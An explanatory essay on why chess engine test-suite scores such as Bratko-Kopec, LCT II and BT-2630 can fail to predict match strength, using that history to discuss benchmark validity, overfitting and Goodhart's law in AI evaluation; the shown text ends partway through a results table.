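# Why Test Scores Can Fail to Predict Competence: Chess Engines and AI Evaluation

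## Two ways to measure a chess engine

A chess engine is a computer program that chooses chess moves. For more than forty years, engine developers have had two ways to tell whether a new version is better than the last. One is to run it on a test suite, a fixed set of positions with known best moves, and count how many it solves. The other is to have it play complete games and count the points it scores. The two measures often agree, but sometimes a new version solves more positions and wins fewer games. This matters outside chess because developers of AI models rely heavily on benchmarks, which, like test suites, are fixed sets of tasks.

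The first position of the Bratko-Kopec Test shows what it means to solve a test position. Ivan Bratko and Danny Kopec designed this suite of 24 positions at the University of Edinburgh in 1982, and Chess Programming Wiki's *Bratko-Kopec Test* page lists them all. In the first, Black is to move, down a bishop but up two pawns. The listed answer is Qd1+, which puts the black queen right next to the white king, undefended. White's only legal move is to take it. Black's bishop then goes to g4, giving check and opening the file for the rook behind it. Wherever the king moves, the rook mates on d1.

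An engine that plays Qd1+ gets the point for this position. To win a game, an engine has to reach a position like this one and play perhaps forty decent moves in a row, mostly in positions that nobody has marked as special.

### How an engine picks a move

Most engines combine search with evaluation. The search plays out the legal moves, the replies to each, and so on. Where it stops, an evaluation function scores the position, usually in hundredths of a pawn. Regan's *Rating Computer Science Via Chess* gives typical values of 300 to 350 for a knight or bishop, about 500 for a rook and 850 to 1,000 for a queen, with adjustments for factors such as pawn structure, mobility and king safety. The engine then works backwards from these position scores, assuming each side picks its best move, and plays the move with the best guaranteed result.

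In the position above, the evaluation depends on search depth. A program that stopped after two half-moves (a half-move is one move by one side) would find the black queen gone and rate Black roughly ten pawns behind. If it searched five half-moves, the same program would find checkmate, which outweighs any amount of material.

The number of positions a chess engine must search grows rapidly with depth. A typical position has 30 to 40 legal moves, and with 35 at every turn, a full search of six half-moves ends in about 1.8 billion positions. Engines therefore prune the search, skipping some lines of play. The safe method, alpha-beta, abandons a move as soon as it finds one refutation. If move A keeps the game level and the first reply examined against move B wins a knight, the engine can skip the other replies to B. At best, alpha-beta reduces the number of positions to around the square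 root of the full total, some 43,000 in this example, without changing the result.

Modern engines also prune in ways that can change the answer, by searching unpromising-looking moves to a smaller depth. According to Regan, an engine that halves the depth for such moves may miss a subtle mate until its nominal depth is twice what the mate requires. In return, the engine can search much deeper along the lines it ranks highest. In Regan's figures, alpha-beta alone leaves an engine with an effective choice of about six moves at each half-move, and reduced searches bring that below two. Settings like these determine how an engine divides a limited amount of computing, so a program that uses more of it on queen sacrifices has less left for quiet moves.

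### Running a suite and running a match

Each test position is one line of text containing a code for where the pieces stand, the side to move, the letters "bm" for best move, the move itself and a label such as BK.01. *An implementation of the Bratko-Kopec Test using python-chess*, a short script by the programmer niklasf, gives the engine 120 seconds per position, compares its move with the listed one and awards one point or none. The script also has a mode that gives partial credit to an engine that preferred the right move partway through and then switched to another. The engine earns a quarter, a third or half a point, depending on when it last had the right move. The rules for people are similar. Kopec Chess Services gives a person two minutes to write down up to four moves in order of preference, and awards a full point if the best move comes first and a half, a third or a quarter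 if it comes lower.

Whoever runs the test chooses the time limit. In *Sanny*, an anonymous newsgroup contributor, Guest (2008), recommended trying 5, 10 and 30 seconds. *EPD test 03.08.2005* (2005), a results page for an engine called BBChess, lists 17 of 24 Bratko-Kopec positions solved at one minute each, and only 12 of 27 from another suite at fifteen minutes each. A suite score is hard to interpret without knowing the time limit and the hardware, but it is quick to get. At five seconds a position, the Bratko-Kopec Test takes two minutes.

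A match takes longer. Chess Programming Wiki's *Engine Testing* page describes a common arrangement, in which the engines start from a fixed set of quiet opening positions and play each one twice with colours reversed, so that a lopsided start favours neither. A win counts one point and a draw half a point. Programmers then express the result as a difference in Elo rating, the scale that chess federations use for human players. If a player's rating is d points above the opponent's, the player's expected share of the points is

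E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

Players with equal ratings each have an expected score of 0.5. For a difference of 100 points, 10^(−0.25) is about 0.562, so E = 1/1.562, or 0.64, which means the higher-rated player should score 64 points in 100 games. With a 5-point advantage, the expected score is 0.507. A player rated 258 points below the opponent has d = −258 and should score about 0.18. The formula uses only rating differences, so adding 500 to every rating in a pool changes no prediction. This is one reason ratings from engine-only lists do not carry over to the human scale.

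Matches have to be long to detect a 5-point rating advantage, which is worth about 7 extra points in 1,000 games. If no game ends in a draw, luck alone typically shifts the total by about 16 points, and a tester needs about 19,000 games before the gain is twice its standard error. Fewer games are needed when some end in draws, or when the tester uses a sequential method, which stops the match once the evidence is clear enough.

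The figure of 258 comes from an experiment. Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026), in *Beyond Search-Imitation*, took a strong neural network that picks its move in a single pass, without search, and trained it further on the solutions to tactical puzzles. On puzzles that it had not met in this training, its accuracy rose from 93.85% to 96.80%. Its rating fell by 258 points. (Against the original network it scored 22%, a little more than the formula predicts, because the rating summarises games against a whole pool of opponents.)

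### What a score is evidence for

Psychological testing has terms for this kind of failure. The *criterion* is the outcome a score is meant to predict, which in chess is game results. *Criterion validity* is how well the score predicts that outcome. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) divides it into concurrent and predictive validity. For a chess suite, concurrent validity is how well scores match players' current ratings, and predictive validity is how well they forecast future results. The Bratko-Kopec Test has some concurrent validity for people. Its designers tried it on players rated from below 1600 to above 2400, and Regan reports that scores ranged from 2 to 21 out of 24 and corresponded clearly with rating, though the samples were small.

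*Construct validity* is a broader concept, the extent to which a score supports claims about the ability the test is supposed to measure. Kopec Chess Services describes the Bratko-Kopec Test as a measure of whether the player has certain chess knowledge. According to Regan, the engine Stockfish 8 settles on the right move in position 22, which the designers thought the hardest, only after searching to depth 26, which takes it less than 20 seconds on an eight-year-old PC. A human master who picks the same move in two minutes has presumably relied on judgement, since nobody calculates 26 half-moves deep across a full board. The point they both earn is equally good evidence that each can find the move, but not equally good evidence that each understands the position. *Encoding, Decodability, and Use* (2026) cites the psychologist Messick for the view that no single statistic can establish construct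 validity, and this example makes that view plausible.

Test suites also do not use a *representative sample* of chess decisions, which would contain each kind of position about as often as it comes up in play. The reason is practical, since a position with several acceptable moves is hard to mark. Corbit describes how a suite is compiled in *Bishop Verses Knight EPD test suite*. The compilers start with about 200 plausible positions, analyse each for at least an hour with a strong engine, and reject those where an alternative turns out nearly as good as the intended answer. In the positions that remain, one move stands out, but real games are full of the kind they reject. Rerunning the suite will not reveal the problem, because a benchmark can return the same score every time and still cover its subject badly, as *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) points out.

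*Overfitting* means tuning a program so closely to particular examples that it does not improve on others. *Proper Engine Testing*, a guide for engine programmers, warns that a change may improve play only in the few positions where the programmer tried it. Overfitting is easy with only 24 positions. A programmer can adjust the value of an exposed king until the engine gets two more answers right, yet learn very little about king safety. Guest remarked that no program gets every answer right in the old suites at fast time limits unless somebody has tuned it to do so.

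The usual defence against overfitting is to test on fresh examples. Miłosz and colleagues did this by removing the test puzzles from the training pool, and the network still improved on them. It had become better at puzzles in general but worse at chess. Testing on fresh positions therefore protects against memorised answers, but it doesn't address the difference between puzzle positions and a game.

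*Goodhart's law*, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is the general principle that when people start optimizing for a measure, it tends to lose the connection with the outcome that made it useful. Suppose a programmer tries to raise an engine's suite score by making it search every check and sacrifice two half-moves deeper than other moves. The engine now finds Qd1+ sooner, but in ordinary positions it spends extra time on hopeless checks and sacrifices, so it searches other moves less deeply. A good suite score, which used to indicate an efficient search, now partly reflects the programmer's effort to raise the score.

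### Ranking engines and improving an engine

Kopec Chess Services calls the Bratko-Kopec Test "very reliable in corresponding to the chess rating of humans and machines". The Chess Programming Wiki warns programmers to be careful about tuning engines on test positions, because an engine that solves them is not necessarily strong in matches. Both statements can be true, although they appear to conflict and people have argued as though they did.

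A suite of test positions can be good at ranking engines but useless or even misleading as a guide to improving one. If one engine solves more positions than a quite different engine, it is probably the stronger player. But when a change to an engine helps it solve more positions, the new version may not be stronger than the old one.

Very different engines usually differ in something that helps them both solve test positions and win games. Search depth is the obvious candidate. Regan reports that Ken Thompson had his machine Belle play against itself at different depths in the early days, and found a gain of about 200 rating points for each extra half-move, with diminishing returns beyond depth 7 in a later experiment. An extra half-move also lets an engine find more combinations, so the suite scores of a slow program, a middling one and a fast one will probably fall in the same order as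 their ratings. Tuning usually leaves the computer and the time per move unchanged but alters how the engine spends that time, which can raise its suite score while making it play worse.

The suite's scores are also coarse. If scores from 2 to 21 span the range from weak club players to masters, at least 800 rating points, then each position is worth an average of 40 points or more. The suite can distinguish a club player from a master but cannot detect a 5-point gain, and a single lucky solution would look like a large gain.

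Even a strong, carefully measured correlation across many engines therefore does not show whether a programmer should tune for the suite. To find that out, someone has to change an engine and play games with both versions. Suites can still be useful to a programmer who distrusts them for tuning. The Chess Programming Wiki recommends them for checking whether a change has broken something and for hints about what knowledge an engine is missing. A version that stops solving positions it used to solve probably has a bug.

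### Why chess is an unusually good case

In chess, we can check whether test scores predict competence because we can measure competence directly from games. Everyone agrees that the point is to win, and the rules determine who has won without a judge. Ratings can shift with the choice of time limits, openings and opponents, but no one disputes that games are the right thing to count.

Regan quotes the computer scientist Tony Marsland, who complained in 1990 that designers still had no acceptable way to estimate a program's performance without "time-consuming and expensive" matches. Regan also counts only a few hundred notable games between humans and computers under tournament conditions in forty years. Test suites were attractive partly because matches took so much time and money. Now two engines can play each other unattended, from the same starting positions, as often as anyone likes.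 By June 2017, volunteers' computers had played more than 485 million test games for Stockfish alone.

A programmer who suspects that a suite score is misleading can check directly, often by leaving some computers running. According to *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess* (2026), chess lets researchers see how much progress in one skill adds to the whole task, while in coding, mathematics or question answering the gap between a benchmark and actual use is far harder to estimate.

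## The first test suites, 1945 to 1993

The earliest well-known suite began as a puzzle book for people. Fred Reinfeld's *Win at Chess* (1945) has 300 positions, mostly from master games, and the reader has to find the winning combination in each. In the first position, White moves the queen to g6, where a pawn can take it. If the pawn takes, a knight recaptures with checkmate. If Black ignores the queen, the queen mates on h7.

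Benn and Kopec pointed out in *The Bratko-Kopec Test Recalibrated* (1993) that Reinfeld did not choose his positions with computers in mind. The positions still suit computers very well, because most of the winning lines are short and end in mate or a gain of material, which even a crude evaluation function can detect. In *A Test Suite for Chess Programs* (1993), Lang and Smith thought the set was good for testing sharp tactics but little else.

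Deep Thought, a chess machine from Carnegie Mellon University, solved 297 of a possible 299 positions from the book, according to Lang and Smith. It used singular extensions, a rule for searching deeper wherever one move looks much better than every alternative, and combinations are full of such moves. A better machine could have solved at most two more positions, so the book was no longer useful for testing the strongest machines. Deep Thought still had much room to improve in actual play. Regan lists it as winning all five of its games at the 1989 world computer championship and losing both its games that year to Garry Kasparov, the human world champion. The book still had some use for testing weaker programs such as GNU Chess, a free program that solved 212 of the 300 positions in 1993 with a minute for each.

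### The Bratko-Kopec Test

Bratko and Kopec wanted to test knowledge that Reinfeld's puzzles leave out. In the introduction to Kopec and Terrie's *Test, Evaluate, and Improve Your Chess* (2013), Kopec recalls that they wanted to show that programs lacked this knowledge, which a player needs to reach master level. So only half of their 24 positions are tactical. The other 12 test the use of a *lever*, a pawn advance that challenges an enemy pawn. A lever usually opens a file or creates a good square for a knight, but it may take many moves for that benefit to become anything a program can count. The Chess Programming Wiki's list of answers gives a pawn move as the only solution for exactly 12 positions.

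Partial credit is straightforward for people, who rank their own moves, but how to award it to programs was unclear from the start. Lim (1992), in *Re: Bratko-Kopec Test*, looked up the original paper for a newsgroup and found that it does not explain how the experimenters obtained a program's second, third and fourth choices. Benn and Kopec later used the clock to award programs partial credit, as niklasf's script does. A program therefore gets a half point for choosing the correct move and then abandoning it, rather than for ranking it second as a person does.

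Regan reports that in the original experiment, Kopec and Bratko's chart put the machine Belle at 2150, the program Chess 4.9 at 2050 and the other programs at 1900 or below. These figures broadly matched the programs' ratings, though Regan cautions that there was little data. Programs did better on the tactical half of the test than on the pawn half.

Marsland (1990), in *The Bratko-Kopec Test Revisited*, was hopeful that test sets could spare designers from having to play matches, since they had worked well in related fields such as pattern recognition. In a newsgroup thread six years later, brucemo (1996), in *Bratko Kopec #2*, cited Marsland's chart of 21 programs, all of which, including Deep Thought, had failed position 2. Positions that call for a pawn move stayed hard for a long time. ChessBase's *IM Daniel Kopec dies at 62* (2016) lists positions 2, 3, 11, 17, 23 and 24 as the toughest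 for computers, and the answer to all six is a pawn move.

### Old positions and new ones

The best early evidence on whether the test measured strength comes from an experiment that Kopec, Monroe Newborn and W. Yu published in 1986, and that Kopec and Terrie reprint. In one part, 44 chess players in Montreal were tested on sets with 20 scored positions, half tactical and half levers. The experimenters had already used the 1982 results to extrapolate a table for converting scores to ratings, so the new scores were a check on that table.

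| Rating | Points according to the table | Players tested | Their average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1600 | 0–4 | 8 | 3.17 |
| 1600–1799 | 5–6 | 12 | 5.93 |
| 1800–1999 | 7–8 | 11 | 8.65 |
| 2000–2199 | 9–12 | 11 | 8.63 |
| 2200–2399 | 13–16 | 1 | 15.50 |
| 2400 and above | 17–20 | 1 | 17.00 |

The test worked fairly well for people. The experimenters' regression gives an F statistic of 52 with 1 and 42 degrees of freedom, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.74 between score and rating. Rating therefore accounted for a little over half of the variation in scores. But the test could not separate the two middle groups, and within most groups individual scores typically differed from the group's average by more than two points. Only two players were rated above 2200, so there was very little evidence about the strongest group.

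After the 1983 world computer championship, the experimenters sent the 22 entrants two sets of 25 positions. One was the published test with slight changes, and the other was new. Ten entrants returned results for both. Their programs averaged 14.0 on the altered set and 10.1 on the new set, and all ten scored lower on the new one.

The new positions may have been harder, which could explain some of the drop, but that explains less well why the drop was so uneven. Belle's score fell from 18.3 to 17.9, while that of a program called Bobby fell from 14.0 to 7.5. Bobby had an estimated rating of 1186, yet it scored 11 on the 20 old positions that allow a comparison with people, which the table converts to a rating above 2000. Human players rated below 1600 had averaged about 3. Kopec, Newborn and Yu suspected that some of the programs' scores came from programmers using the published test as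 a training set.

In their figures for the ten programs, the correlation between suite score and estimated rating is 0.58 for the old positions and 0.79 for the new. The gap remains without Belle, an outlier, at 0.45 and 0.67. Ten programs are too few to rule out chance, and the ratings were themselves estimates. Still, we would expect such a gap if some programmers had tuned their programs to the old positions, because that would inflate some scores and not others and make those positions a worse guide to strength. The test was only about a year old at the time.

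### Six programs in 1993

Benn and Kopec gave the original 24 positions to six commercial programs. Four ran on the same kind of PC, with an 80386 processor at 33 MHz. Sargon IV ran on a Macintosh, and the Excel 68000 was a dedicated chess computer from 1987. To measure how far each program leaned towards tactics they defined a bias

B = 12 × (T − L) / S

where T is the score on the tactical positions, L the score on the lever positions and S the total. A program with equal scores on both halves gets 0, and one that solves only tactical positions gets 12. For M-Chess, with 12 tactical points and 3 lever points, B is 12 × 9/15, or 7.2. The last column below gives the rating from the Swedish list, which rests on hundreds of games for each program. Two of the six had no Swedish rating.

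| Program | T | L | S | B | Rating from the test | Swedish rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| M-Chess | 12 | 3 | 15 | 7.20 | about 2300 | 2127 |
| Sargon V | 10 | 4 | 14 | 5.14 | about 2250 | none |
| Zarkov 2.5 | 10 | 3 | 13 | 6.46 | about 2200 | 2018 |
| CM3000 | 8 | 5 | 13 | 2.77 | about 2200 | 1938 |
| Excel 68000 | 8 | 4.25 | 12.25 | 3.67 | about 2150 | 1915 |
| Sargon IV | 7 | 4 | 11 | 3.27 | about 2100 | none |

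All six programs were stronger on tactics, as programs had been in 1982. Benn and Kopec put most weight on the last two columns. They conceded that the ratings differed, but noted that the order was identical and that a test taking under an hour had reproduced the ranking from hundreds of games. They concluded that the test was still a valid "quick-and-dirty" tool.

Four programs are a small sample for that conclusion. The middle two also tied on the test despite being 80 points apart on the Swedish list, so their scores didn't predict which was stronger. If suite scores were unrelated to strength, 2 of the 24 possible orders of the four programs would still have fitted the results, a chance of about 8%.

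The tactical scores rank the four programs in the same order as the Swedish ratings, apart from a tie at the bottom. On the lever positions, both of the weaker programs beat both of the stronger ones. With four programs this may be luck, but the agreement that Benn and Kopec found came from the tactical positions, which most resemble Reinfeld's puzzles, and not from the pawn knowledge that the test was meant to reveal.

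The estimates also exceed the Swedish ratings by 173, 182, 262 and 235 points, an average of 213. Benn and Kopec were not worried by this and suggested adjusting the ratings in the conversion table. That partly answers the problem, because only rating differences matter. Subtracting 213 points from each estimate leaves errors of between 22 and 49 points. These are respectable, but the correction comes from the same four programs, and the whole group spans only 212 points.

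About half of the offset seems to come from the conversion table. Benn and Kopec took the table from the 1986 experiment, where the maximum score was 20, and applied it to a test with a maximum of 24. They changed only the top band, from 17–20 to 17–24. A program with 13 points still got a rating of 2200, even though it had four more positions in which to earn them. Scaling the scores down to 20 positions and reading the table the same way reduces the average excess to about 105 points.

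A new table cannot correct for tuning. Benn and Kopec gave two explanations for the rise in scores since 1982, and said that both could be true. The first was that programs and hardware had improved, which they certainly had. Thompson (1990) remarked that only the best computers had played at master level in the early 1980s, whereas machines sold in shops now did. The second explanation was that programmers had tuned their programs to the test. If so, each program's score is too high by a different amount, depending on what its programmer did. Bobby would have needed a correction of more than 800 points and Belle hardly any.

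Tuning could be a legitimate way to improve a program. Kopec says many developers took the idea of levers from the test and used it to improve their programs' pawn play. Doing this well also raises the score, but someone who sees only the score can't tell such a program from one that has just learned 12 pawn moves.

### A suite from a scanner

Many critics of the Bratko-Kopec Test complained about its size. Hans Berliner, Kopec and Ed Northam had set out to build a replacement of about 500 positions, sorted by some 82 chess themes. According to Lang and Smith, the three produced about 20 positions before giving up, apparently because their standards of accuracy were so high.

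Kevin Lang and Warren Smith, at the NEC Research Institute, instead collected positions from published chess sources. They described themselves as poor chess players and saw no reason to compose or classify positions when chess authors had been doing it for decades. Lang wrote software to find the diagrams on scanned pages and recognise the pieces, and a person checked its readings. People typed in the first move of each answer. The finished suite had 5,551 positions from about 25 sources and took some 90 hours to run at a minute per position.

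About 2,530 of the positions are tactical, including all of *Win at Chess* and another 1,001 from a second Reinfeld book. About 800 test positional play, including the 24 from Bratko and Kopec. Another 2,100 or so are endgames, most from one volume of an encyclopedia. There are only 110 opening positions, because Lang and Smith could find no book of opening exercises. They took most of these from the collected games of two world champions, choosing positions where the notes gave a single best move, which the player had usually missed. They admitted that this might be a poor test.

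A collection this broad can show a programmer where a program is weak. GNU Chess solved 46% of the whole collection at a minute per position. It solved 71% of *Win at Chess*, 45% of the encyclopedia endings, 28% of the openings and 18% of the hardest positional set. Its lowest score, 16%, was on a set of 50 very difficult combinations, so scores varied more within tactics than between categories. The program also froze on 85 positions, which counted as failures even though the cause was a bug rather than weak chess.

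Lang and Smith then gave GNU Chess fifteen minutes per position on four of the smaller sets. They reported a 75% improvement on the hard combinations and only 3.5% on the positional, planning and endgame problems. These figures are not comparable, because the first is a relative gain (from 8 to 14 solved out of 50) and the second is in percentage points (from 48 to 53 solved out of 144). The relative gains are 75% and 10%, or 12 and 3.5 percentage points. Extra time still helped more with tactics, though the difference depends on a handful of positions. The 1986 experiment had a similar result on a mixed set of 45 positions, many of them strategic. The program Ostrich scored 6.66 on one processor and 7.25 on seven.

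Lang and Smith did not check whether scores on their suite matched ratings. They had results from one program and asked readers to send in more. They also reported that the programmers of Socrates II had found a new use for a suite, tuning their program to solve the positions faster. Meanwhile, J. B. Nielsen had devised a test whose points were supposed to add up to a rating.

### Wrong answers in the key

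A suite this large was bound to contain mistakes, and Lang and Smith tried to estimate how many. Years of use had revealed one wrong answer in *Win at Chess* and 24 *cooks*, alternative solutions as good as the listed one, most of them not serious. The Bratko-Kopec Test had one cook. Lang and Smith could also check for typing errors because chess authors copy from one another, so 203 positions appeared more than once in the collection. The answers differed for four of these positions, and two of the differences were Lang and Smith's own typing errors. They guessed that 2 to 3% of the items were faulty, not counting the harmless cooks.

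They thought this hardly mattered as long as no program could score 80%. The reason is simple arithmetic. Suppose that a fraction e of the items have wrong answers, and that a program always gets those items marked wrong. If its score is s, the share of its failures that are really the key's fault is

e / (1 − s)

With e at 2.5%, faulty items account for about 5% of the failures of a program that scores 46%, as GNU Chess did. They account for an eighth of the failures at a score of 80% and half at 95%. A program that always plays the right move can score at most 97.5%. A program that scores higher has matched some of the test's wrong answers, perhaps because somebody tuned it to do so. Near the top of the scale, a stronger program can therefore score lower than a weaker one.

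Lang and Smith hoped that results from many programs would expose the bad items over time. This works for a mistyped move but is much harder when experts disagree about the answer, as they did over Bratko-Kopec position 2.

The position comes from a 1932 game, and the listed answer is to advance the d-pawn and let Black take it. In return White gets an open file, a strong square for a knight and a better pawn front. Hans Kmoch, whose book on pawn play made the position known, thought White should then win rather easily, though the game ended in a draw. Bruce Moreland said in the 1996 thread that he had left his engine Ferret searching the position for more than a day, and it never chose the move. By then two other engines, Rebel and DarkThought, chose it within seconds. An advertisement for Rebel cited this as proof that the program could sacrifice material for positional advantage.

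Martin Borriss, another participant, could not find a win after the sacrifice and wondered whether missing the sacrifice was a fault. He showed the position to a leading grandmaster, who thought that White had good compensation for the pawn but probably no forced win. Moreland had Ferret play itself twice, once from the position after the sacrifice and once from the original position, where it chose a quiet rook move. Both games were drawn. But a contributor playing White after the sacrifice reached what he considered a won endgame against Rebel, though he admitted to taking back some moves. These results don't settle whether the sacrifice wins, but if the doubters were right, the 21 failures in Marsland's chart are not evidence of weakness, and the programs that "solved" the position got their point by overestimating White's chances.

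Borriss also thought that the line of play DarkThought calculated after the sacrifice contained inferior moves and probably did not justify giving up the pawn. The key records only the first move, so the answer still counts as correct.

Kopec and Terrie checked all their positions by computer for the 2013 edition of their book. They replaced or revised some and changed the solutions to others, "with some embarrassment in a few cases".

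## Formulas that turned suite scores into ratings, 1991 to 2006

Kopec and Bratko's table could only place a program in a rating band 200 points wide. From 1991 on, several designers published formulas that turned a suite result into a single rating, meant to match the one the program would earn in games. Some formulas were quite accurate for the programs their designers had available, but they were much less reliable for stronger programs, later versions and faster computers.

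### Fitting a line to rated engines

The standard way to get such a formula is to start with engines that already have ratings from games. The designer runs them all on the suite, plots rating against score, and draws the straight line

R = a + b × s

where s is the score and R the estimated rating. The designer picks a and b to make the squared errors, added up over all the engines, as small as possible. The slope b is then the number of rating points that go with one more point on the suite. To rate a new engine, a tester runs it on the suite and reads its rating off the line. The method also works with solution times, except that the line then slopes downwards.

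A line fitted to one group of engines may not hold for others. J. B. Nielsen's 1991 test had this problem. According to Lang and Smith, Nielsen assigned points to each position so that a computer's total would approximate its Swedish rating, but he did not explain how he chose them. A computer could also get up to 40 points for having a large opening book. Across 46 computers the typical error was about 80 points, but Deep Thought's estimate was 379 points too low. Lang and Smith suspected that the system worked only within a narrow range of ratings.

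They had never seen Nielsen's positions, so they could not say what went wrong. One plausible cause is that too few of the positions were hard, as in Reinfeld's book. Scores then level off while ratings keep rising, so a line fitted to ordinary machines underestimates the ratings of the strongest ones.

The Louguet Chess Test II (LCT II), which the French journalist Frédéric Louguet introduced in 1994, had a better record. An engine's rating is 1900 plus the points it earns on 35 positions. *LCT II info* (Corbit, 2001) reposts Louguet's guide to the test. Louguet gave five programs as examples, all running on a 90 MHz Pentium.

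| Program | LCT II rating | Swedish rating | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genius 3.0 | 2425 | 2447 | −22 |
| Rebel 6.0 | 2405 | 2430 | −25 |
| Hiarcs 3.0 | 2440 | 2420 | +20 |
| MChess Pro 4 | 2360 | 2377 | −17 |
| Fritz 3 | 2380 | 2371 | +9 |

The average error is 19 points, but the five programs are so close in strength that guessing their average Swedish rating, 2409, for each would have given an average error of only 28 points.

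These five programs also show why extrapolation is risky. The least-squares line through them is 1989 + 0.84 × points, while Louguet's rule is 1900 + points. All five programs scored between 460 and 540 points, a range in which the two rules differ by at most 14 rating points. At the maximum of 1,050 points, the rules give 2867 and 2950, and five programs with such similar scores cannot show which rule is right for a much stronger program.

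Some designers stated the range of playing strength their tests suited. Louguet called his test useless for entry-level programs. In *The new YAZGAC*, a newsgroup post, mclane (1997) transcribed the Yazgac test, a set of 40 positions from a German magazine. Its formula was valid only for ratings from 2000 to 2600.

### How the rules worked

Larry Kaufman, an international master, published the CCR One-Hour Test in the magazine *Computer Chess Reports* in 1994. *1 Hour CCR Test by IM Larry Kaufman* (Turnmire, 2001) gives the instructions. The engine thinks for two minutes about each of 25 opening positions. The tester notes its preferred move after 15 seconds, 30 seconds, one minute and two minutes, and awards a point each time the move is right. In a few positions, any move except a particular mistake earns the point. The tester multiplies the total by 8 and adds 1800 for a Swedish rating,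 1900 for a British one or 2000 for an American one.

Another version of the rule multiplies the points by 10 and adds 1700. MacChess 2.5, a Macintosh program, scored 45 points, so this version gives it a rating of 450 + 1700 = 2150. Kaufman's Swedish rule gives it 2160. The two versions agree at 50 points and differ by 100 rating points at a perfect score.

LCT II awards 30 points for a solution in under 10 seconds, 25 in under 30 seconds, 20 in under 90 seconds, 15 in under 3 minutes, 10 in under 6.5 minutes and 5 within 10 minutes. The solution time is when the engine chooses the right move and no longer changes it. An engine that finds the move at 32 seconds, drops it, and returns to it at 7:16 gets 5 points.

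BT-2630, a German test, bases its rating on total solution time. Chris Whittington, the programmer of Chess System Tal, explained the rule in a newsgroup thread. The tester adds up the solution times in seconds, counting 900 for any position the engine fails to solve, divides the total by 30 and subtracts the result from 2630. Since the suite has 30 positions, the rating is 2630 minus the average solution time in seconds, and each failure lowers the rating by 30 points.

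BS-2830 squares the total time instead, and a later suite called IQ6 uses only the percentage of positions solved. The table gives the five rules and the ratings each produces for an engine that solves nothing and for one that solves everything immediately.

| Test | Positions and time limit | Rule | Nothing solved | Everything solved at once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CCR (Swedish scale) | 25, two minutes | 1800 + 8 × points | 1800 | 2600 |
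| LCT II | 35, ten minutes | 1900 + points | 1900 | 2950 |
| BT-2630 | 30, fifteen minutes | 2630 − total seconds / 30 | 1730 | 2630 |
| BS-2830 | 27, fifteen minutes | 2830 − (total minutes / 17)² | 2262 | 2830 |
| IQ6 | 188, ten seconds | 1995 + 6.7 × percentage solved | 1995 | 2665 |

The lowest ratings these formulas can give are high. An engine that failed every position in BS-2830 would still be rated 2262. In the 2021 forum thread *Hitting a wall at ~1860 Elo*, Stuart Cracraft, who co-wrote GNU Chess, recommended IQ6, which cannot give a rating below 1995, to a programmer whose engine was stuck at about 1860.

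According to the notes in the IQ6 file, its compiler reached the 188 positions by removing 131 easy positions, 16 hard ones, 12 in which the task was to avoid a move, 6 duplicates and 7 with problems from an original set of 360. A further revision, IQ5, involved many changes but did not estimate strength any better, so for IQ6 the compiler went back to the version before IQ5. The compiler called the result an estimate of tactical strength, a more modest claim than most of the other designers made.

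The squared term in BS-2830 makes the same reduction in total time worth far more to a weak engine than to a strong one. If an engine that has failed every position solves one instantly, its total drops from 405 minutes to 390 and its rating rises by 41 points. An engine that has solved all but one position instantly has a total of 15 minutes, and solving the last one instantly cuts that to zero but raises its rating by less than one point. The designers may have chosen a curve because it fitted their programs better, but it leaves the test almost unable to separate very strong engines.

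*Lösung eines alten Problems* (Schubert, 2017) lists a 1998 revision of the formula, in which the rating is 2830 − T/1.5 − (T/22)², with T the total time in minutes. Schubert also lists five more formulas from 2000 to 2002 and considers the whole family systematically flawed and simply wrong. One of the five, for the GS-2930 test, subtracts 1.5 points per minute from 2930. The test has 14 positions and allows twenty minutes for each, so an engine that solved none of them would be rated 2510.

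### One engine, three ratings

If these formulas all measured playing strength, an engine should get about the same rating from each. *Test results of BBChess 0.99* and a similar page for version 1.0 let readers check this. The tester ran both versions on the same type of processor, the first in 2005 and the second in 2006. The *DarkThought* website has results from May 1999 for Ernst Heinz's program of that name on the same three suites.

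| Test | BBChess 0.99 | BBChess 1.0 | Change | DarkThought |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BS-2830 | 2575 (12 of 27 solved) | 2691 (16) | +116 | 2734 (18) |
| BT-2630 | 2371 (22 of 30 solved) | 2282 (19) | −89 | 2526 (27) |
| LCT II | 2355 (20 of 35 solved) | 2440 (19) | +85 | 2645 (28) |

BBChess 1.0 has ratings 409 points apart. A constant offset between the scales could explain part of the spread and would cancel out in a comparison between two engines, but the gap between engines also varies by suite. DarkThought leads BBChess 1.0 by 43 points on BS-2830, 205 on LCT II and 244 on BT-2630.

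The tests also disagree on whether BBChess improved. The new version rated higher than the old one on LCT II but lower on BT-2630, and the individual solution times show why. On BT-2630, both versions solved 19 of the same positions. The new version solved 18 of these in a total of 33 seconds, compared with 451 for the old one, but this gained it only 14 rating points. It lost those 14 points by taking seven minutes longer on the remaining position, and another 88 by failing three positions that the old version had solved in 6, 17 and 28 seconds.

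The new version solved one fewer position on LCT II, yet its rating rose by 85. It solved 16 positions in under ten seconds, up from 10, and each of these earned the full 30 points. So BT-2630 mostly penalised failures, while LCT II mostly rewarded speed. Neither formula shows which matters more in a game, which has to be tested empirically.

The result also depends on the curve used to convert total time into a rating. For the same total time, the revised BS-2830 formula gives BBChess 1.0 a rating of about 2613 instead of 2691, a drop of 78 points.

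Users noticed reversals like these in commercial programs. Turnmire reported in a later post, *Re: ATTN : CCC users - 1 Hour CCR Test* (2001), that the CCR test rated Chessmaster 5000 at 2648 but Chessmaster 8000 at only 2600 on the same computer. Changing a search setting in the newer program raised its rating to 2672. The highest and lowest of these ratings are nine test points apart, out of 100.

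A Fritz user found that a new version solved 20 of the 27 BS-2830 positions, while the old one had solved 24. ChessBase replied in *Observation on positional tests* that a single run is worthless for a parallel engine, which divides its search among several processors and can take different times, or even choose different moves, on successive runs. ChessBase advised repeating the test up to 100 times and added that tactical tests were no real indication of playing strength.

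### Chessmaster 6000 and the "meaningless elo number"

In May 1999 Patrick Goette, a new owner of Chessmaster 6000, asked an online forum to explain some LCT II results from a 166 MHz Pentium.

| | Virtual Chess 1.02 | Hiarcs 6.0 | Chessmaster 6000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positional play (maximum 420) | 200 | 210 | 145 |
| Tactics (maximum 360) | 195 | 235 | 280 |
| Endgames (maximum 270) | 60 | 95 | 120 |
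| LCT II rating | 2355 | 2440 | 2445 |

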